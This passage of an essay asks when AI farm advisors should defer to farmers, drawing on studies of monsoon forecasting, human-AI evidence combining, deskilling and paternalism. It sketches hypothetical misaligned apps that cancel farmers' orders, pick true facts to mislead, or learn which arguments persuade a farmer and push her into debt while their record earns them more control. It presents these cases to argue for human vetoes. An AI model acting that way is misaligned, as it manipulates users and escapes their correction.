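Guo and Spiess tested this on data from 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with a simulated buyer who had to estimate each home's features and value. They scaled the buyer's error to equal 1 when the buyer saw no facts. Showing the same ten facts about every home cut the error to 0.39, while choosing ten facts for each home cut it to 0.16. Showing all 43 available facts gave an error of 0.24, worse than showing the ten chosen for each home, because some true facts made the buyer's estimates less accurate. Similarly, a farmer who hears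 that last month was unusually wet may overestimate the water in her soil if a hot week has since dried it out.

No real buyers took part, and the algorithm knew each home's value, so it could pick the facts that would lead the buyer to the right estimate. A farm advisor has only its own forecast, so the same method would pick facts that lead the farmer to agree with that forecast, even when it is wrong. The advisor should therefore include the best evidence for her side and let her see the rest of the evidence too. Guo and Spiess also assume that the system and the person want the same thing, but a pesticide seller may not want what the farmer wants, and could mislead her using only true facts.

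The advisor can then suggest a step she can reverse. She could wait two days and count again, or leave a few rows unsprayed to see whether the insecticide makes a difference. If the app places orders, it might preselect the smallest bottle, as long as it tells her what it did and why. The Stanford encyclopedia cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice worked just as well when people knew someone had set it to influence them.

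If she still wants to spray the whole field, the decision is hers. The advisor should tell her how to do it safely, without repeating the argument in every message, and ask her at harvest how it went.

### The case for insisting

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) states the basic argument for interfering: if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Suppose the advisor is right 95 percent of the time when it is this sure, and a family is about to spend all its savings on seed that will fail. A polite warning is easy to give, but if the family ignores it, they could lose their land and with it most of their future choices. It would be odd to let that happen out of respect for their freedom. People also accept some compulsion for their own good, such as seat-belt laws, because they know they don't always act sensibly.

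One reply is that the family's refusal is evidence that the advisor is wrong. Suppose that farmers who have heard the advisor's reasons still refuse 20 percent of the time when it is right and 90 percent of the time when it is wrong, because they often know something it doesn't. A refusal then lowers the chance that the advisor is right from 95 to 81 percent. But if a right decision would do as much good as a wrong one would do harm, overriding the family would still do more good than harm on average, so the advisor's uncertainty isn't enough to defeat the case for insisting.

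The better reply is about the effects of overriding people habitually. Arneson notes the argument that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, even if it sometimes helps. A farmer whose app cancels her orders can buy from a shop instead and stop telling the app what she plants. The app would then lose information it needs to be right. If consent matters in itself, it would also have wronged the farmers it overrode.

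An advisor can often get most of the benefit by asking in advance. For farmers like those in Busia, who had decided to buy fertilizer but kept putting it off, an app could offer to order it right after the harvest and let them cancel.

This reply is weakest when a mistake can't be undone and there is no time to discuss it. Mill's example is a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in a language he understands. Under what the encyclopedia calls soft paternalism, a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, but must let him go if he does. Similarly, if a farmer orders a weedkiller that would also kill her maize, an app could hold the order until she confirms that she knows this. If she does, perhaps because she is clearing the field to plant beans, the app should send the weedkiller.

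## Does the case for deferring weaken as the advisor becomes more capable?

A farming app might hold a weedkiller order until the farmer confirms it, in case she knows something the app has no data on. As AI systems learn more about farms, farmers' answers will change the systems' plans less often, and at some point asking farmers might only add mistakes. A 2026 mathematical model shows when that could happen, though the result depends heavily on what the AI system can observe and whose aims it serves.

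### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) compares a person deciding alone, a person deciding with an AI system's recommendation, and the AI system deciding alone. It treats evidence as a pool of equally useful cues, such as a rainfall record or a neighbour's report of damp soil. The person and the AI system each have some of the cues, and each averages its own into a single estimate. A more capable system uses more cues. The overlap is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has.

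Someone who combined the two estimates perfectly would never do worse than the AI system alone. But Amin and colleagues assume that people treat the system's estimate as if it were based on separate evidence. Suppose a farmer expects late rain because of a radio bulletin, and an app that used the same bulletin also predicts late rain. She becomes more confident because she counts the same evidence twice. The app helps her only if its new information improves her judgment more than this double-counting harms it.

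Suppose the farmer has 12 cues about the best planting date, and what everyone in the district knows about the usual date is worth another 12. She already has two-thirds of the app's cues. The table applies the model's formulas to these invented numbers and shows the average squared error, scaled so that the farmer's error when she decides alone is 100.

| Cues the app uses | App alone | Farmer with app, double-counting | Farmer with app, combining perfectly |
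|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 133 | 101 | 97 |
| 12 | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| 15 | 89 | 93 | 86 |

An app with six cues adds only two new ones, and she does slightly better if she ignores it. An app with 12 cues helps her. With 15, the app does better alone, even though she still has two cues it lacks.

The double-counting column is proportional to

1/*T* + 2*s*/*T*²,

where *T* is the total number of cues, counting shared ones twice, and *s* is the number of shared cues. The first term is the error she would have if all the cues really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

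When the overlap is below one-half, even a weak app's advice helps her, until the app becomes good enough to do better alone. When the overlap is between one-half and a higher limit (three-quarters in this example), a weak app's advice harms her, a stronger app's advice helps her, and an even stronger app should decide alone. Above that limit, giving her the app's advice is never the best arrangement, and the app should take over as soon as it has more cues than she does.

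Whatever the overlap, if an AI system keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't, the system deciding alone will eventually outperform people using its advice. Amin and colleagues call this unavoidable. In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, doctors often stuck to their own wrong answers despite advice. A doctor who does that will also fall behind a strong enough system.

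But perfect combining gives the lowest error in every row, so the result also supports helping people combine evidence better. Amin and colleagues suggest training people, designing interfaces that separate new evidence from old, and building AI systems to predict what people miss. The app could tell the farmer that it used the same radio bulletin she did, plus two soil readings she hasn't seen. In the first row, seeing those two readings separately would cut her error to 92, because she could give them their full weight instead of estimating them from an average.

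### What can the AI system observe, and whose aims does it serve?

The AI system will eventually decide better alone than the farmer does with its help only if it can keep finding cues. Suppose that the app can observe only 12 cues, and the farmer already has three of them. She also has nine others, such as how the bottom corner of her field drains. By the model's formulas, the app would need about 31 cues to do better alone than she does with its help. It can never have more than 12, so she should go on deciding, even though she double-counts the three cues they share. Her error with the app's help would be 78, compared with 100 for either of them alone.

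Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay about the same as long as AI systems draw on the same sources, but they accept that new sensors could change it. For example, a soil probe can measure conditions in the bottom corner of the field that even a better language model couldn't get from the same manuals.

A person's evidence can also be worth more when combined with an AI system's than it seems on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 percent of sick patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. If only one of them is available, a flagged patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease. If both flag a patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83 percent. Testing the AI system alone would not show how much the doctor adds.

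The model also leaves out an arrangement that would suit an app, in which the app asks the farmer for her evidence and combines it with its own. If the app asks where she heard that the rain will be late, it can avoid counting the bulletin twice. She could still decide what to do with the result.

That last step matters because the model takes the aim as given. Squared error treats planting ten days too early as being as bad as planting ten days too late. For a farmer with one bag of seed, planting too early could be far worse. An app that ignored this could learn the best date for an average farmer perfectly and still choose the wrong date for her. More weather cues wouldn't fix the mistake.

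### Forecasting the monsoon

Farmers have long had to judge for themselves when the rains will start, but forecasters are now becoming better at it than they are. In much of India, farmers have to choose crops and buy seed before they know when the monsoon will come. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) found that farmers in Telangana state were about right on average in 2022, but some expected the rain up to four weeks earlier than others. Those who expected it later invested less in their farms. Past records suggest that a monsoon three weeks late cuts rice yields by 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent.

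The economists ran a randomised trial in 250 villages. Farmers in 100 villages could buy a forecast about a month before the rains, those in another 50 could buy insurance against a late monsoon, and the rest got neither. The forecast was statistical, not AI-based, and had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years. Farmers showed when they expected the rains to start by spreading ten beans over a calendar divided into roughly two-week periods.

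The forecast was for an ordinary year, and it was right. It cut the average gap between farmers' expected date and the actual date from about ten days to about seven. Farmers moved their expectations only part of the way towards the forecast.

The forecast was good news for the third of farmers who had expected the latest rain. Compared with similar farmers without the forecast, they farmed more land, were more likely to plant cash crops, and spent more. Their overall investment rose by 0.31 standard deviations. The middle third learned nothing new and changed little. The third who had expected early rain cultivated less land, though the fall in their overall investment could be due to chance. An average over all three groups would have hidden much of this response. Food consumption per person rose by 7 percent across the groups, which suggests that the forecast left families better off.

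The farmers' first guesses averaged close to the real date, so asking a few hundred of them might have worked nearly as well that year. In 2025, experience was less reliable. The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. A farmer who took the early start as a sign of early rain could have sown too soon. That year the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts that predicted the pause.

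*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts that combined two AI weather models with a simple statistical model of what farmers already expect. A farmer who has seen no steady rain by late June knows that the monsoon didn't come in early June. In one region, past dates alone suggest a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it hasn't started by 26 June, ruling out the earlier dates raises that chance to 42 percent.

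More than a week ahead, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat this simple model of a farmer's expectations, but the blend of all three did, up to four weeks ahead. The best forecast therefore included information that any farmer could have reported by looking outside. The comparison favors farmers, though, because the statistical model drew on 124 years of rain-gauge records, while real farmers in Telangana disagreed by weeks.

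Farmers also helped define what the forecast should predict. In focus groups, they generally didn't regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon, so the researchers excluded it. The messages gave farmers probabilities instead of instructions. A 30 percent chance that the first rains are a false start might be too risky for a family that lives on its harvest, but acceptable to one with a steady wage.

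IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31 to 52 percent of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had changed their planting decisions. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are better evidence of a forecast's value than one season's harvest, because a farmer may sensibly give up some yield for safety. But that is true only if farmers understood the forecast, and farmers may overstate their changes in a phone survey. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a randomised roll-out in Odisha, which should give firmer evidence.

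The 2026 season was difficult too. The weather office expected the monsoon to reach Kerala, in the far south, on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June and then stalled. *India’s monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) put the national rainfall deficit in mid-June at 38 percent. The Kerala forecast is separate from the AI forecasts of local rain, so its error doesn't show how accurate those are. But *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) points out that a forecast nine days off for a whole coastline could be further off for a single field.

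The AI forecasts of 2025 covered squares more than 200 kilometres across, so farmers still had to judge how their own valley differed. The crop scientist Arun Shanker warns in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that a wrong call can kill seedlings and force farmers to sow again. An advisor with a good forecast should give little weight to a farmer's hunch about rain across the region three weeks from now, but much more to her report that the last early rain ran off her slope without soaking in.

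### What could better tools replace?

The monsoon was relatively easy to forecast because people had recorded rainfall for more than a century. Of the four kinds of local knowledge, particulars will probably be the first that the advisor no longer needs from the farmer, wherever someone can measure them cheaply. A soil probe can replace her estimate of moisture, and a camera may replace her count of caterpillars. Facts that nobody has a reason to record, such as the half-bottle of insecticide next door, will reach the advisor only if somebody mentions them. An advisor that is better at conversation can learn more of these facts, but it still has to get them from the farmer.

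Tacit skill is partly judging and partly doing. Software can take over some of the judging, such as spotting a sick leaf in a photograph. But an advisor that can only talk can't replace a farmer's feel for how deep to push a seed into wet clay, because someone still has to plant the seed, at least until a machine can.

Know-how that fits one place is harder to classify. Once an advisor has recorded a method like Mat Isa's, it can use other people's results to learn where the method works. With data from thousands of farms, it might also discover methods that no single farmer would. But when a new pest arrives, farmers will often be the first to try something, and the advisor can only learn about it afterwards.

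People's aims and limits will probably remain a reason to defer for the longest. An advisor with years of records of a farmer's purchases and conversations might predict her wishes better than her neighbours could. But after a death in the family she could decide that she wants less debt, and no earlier record would contain that decision. Even a correct prediction isn't consent, so it is still up to her to decide how much hunger to risk for a better harvest.

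### When people lose the skill to check

Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, used to predict the monsoon's arrival mostly from his own experience. After the 2025 forecast proved accurate, he said he would rely on scientists' information in future, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. His response is reasonable and doesn't show that he has lost any skill. But if his children never learn to judge the season for themselves, the family won't have a second opinion when a forecast is wrong.

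The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI systems to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the systems arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

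The doctors may have become used to the software pointing things out, but the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. That suggests something else had changed, perhaps the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have been paying less attention instead, which would be easier to reverse.

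*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a later randomised experiment in which 52 programmers worked with unfamiliar software, some of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The experiment shows that people with the assistant learned less in one short session, not that they lost a skill they already had. But they would need to be able to find errors to check an AI system's work.

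Suppose an app's advice is badly wrong for four in every 100 farmers, and three of those four would normally notice. If farmers stop inspecting their own fields, four will follow bad advice instead of one, even though the app is as accurate as before.

Reliance can also make people look redundant. A farmer who gets her planting date from the app will agree with it and share its mistakes. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the overlap would then rise towards one, and the app should decide alone once it has more evidence than she does. A developer who checked at that point would correctly find that farmers added nothing, but this would be partly because they had relied on the app.

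Many skills aren't worth preserving, but people should keep those that would reveal a serious mistake when nothing else would. An app could ask the farmer for her own caterpillar count or planting date before it shows its estimate. She might find this tiresome, so the app should ask only when a mistake would be serious. Answering would keep her in practice and give the developers an independent check on the app.

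### Accurate advice with the wrong aim

An advisor can be very capable and still not be trustworthy. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who have come to serve ants. In one story, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms, release them next to ant colonies, and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The same aim would have made these humans good protectors if they could only throw spears, but it became disastrous because they could also farm.

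Similarly, a weak app that aims only to increase a farmer's yield might recommend a little too much fertilizer. A stronger one might arrange a loan for her, learn which arguments persuade her, and raise her harvest every year while she goes deeper into debt. Its yield predictions would all come true, so its record would seem to justify giving it more control. The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure what the person wants, but this app would be wrongly certain that the farmer cares only about yield.

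That is a reason to let people refuse advice even if their refusals make results slightly worse on average. Suppose a veto costs a farmer $4 a season, because she sometimes blocks good advice, but would save her $200 a season if the app's aims were faulty. She should keep the veto if the chance of faulty aims is more than about 2 percent. A developer would find it hard to rule that out, and the same fault could affect every user at once.

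Dessein found that handing over a decision completely is usually better than keeping a veto, which seems to suggest the opposite. But his result assumes that the person delegating knows how far the other side's aims differ from hers, and that the difference isn't extreme. A farmer can't easily tell either about an app.

A veto also only protects people from harms they can recognise. Conitzer's ants could not have understood what an anteater farm was, even if the humans had explained it. A farmer can recognise a loan or an order for 500 kilograms of fertilizer, so a veto works well in those cases. She probably won't notice if an app is slowly steering her whole district towards one seed company. To catch that, someone would have to compare the advice given on many farms.

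### What the ants missed

Conitzer worries most that serving the ants strictly on their own terms would waste much of what humans could do for them. In most of his other stories, the humans' aims cause no trouble, but a disease kills the ants. In one, the humans build bridges and fight predators as the ants would want, but never study disease. In another, they identify the fungus responsible but are only allowed to pass on information, and nobody can explain infection to an ant. In a third, they are allowed to lead infected ants away from the colony, because ants can understand that, but not to develop an antifungal.

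Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. In one story, they treat the ant hill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, without asking whether the ants might have liked to spread. In another, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood modern physics. Conitzer doubts this question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would be very different creatures. He finds no completely satisfactory arrangement.

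Farmers who accepted only methods they already understood would also miss gains. The rice growers of Indramayu, for example, would have kept picking stemborer eggs by hand. But unlike ants, they could learn from the coordinator and then work out for themselves when to sow. Conitzer accepts that if AI is only somewhat more intelligent than people, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, with effort and help. Most farm advice today is well within the range where they can.

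People can also judge some things they don't understand by their results. A farmer needn't know how a microbe protects maize roots to see that the treated strip yielded more. But a trial strip wouldn't quickly reveal side effects that take ten years to appear, and it couldn't test a treatment that works only if the whole district uses it at once. In those cases, an advisor that is right but can't demonstrate it may have to let farmers lose part of their harvest. If confidence were enough to let an advisor override farmers, they would have no protection from an equally confident advisor with the wrong aim.
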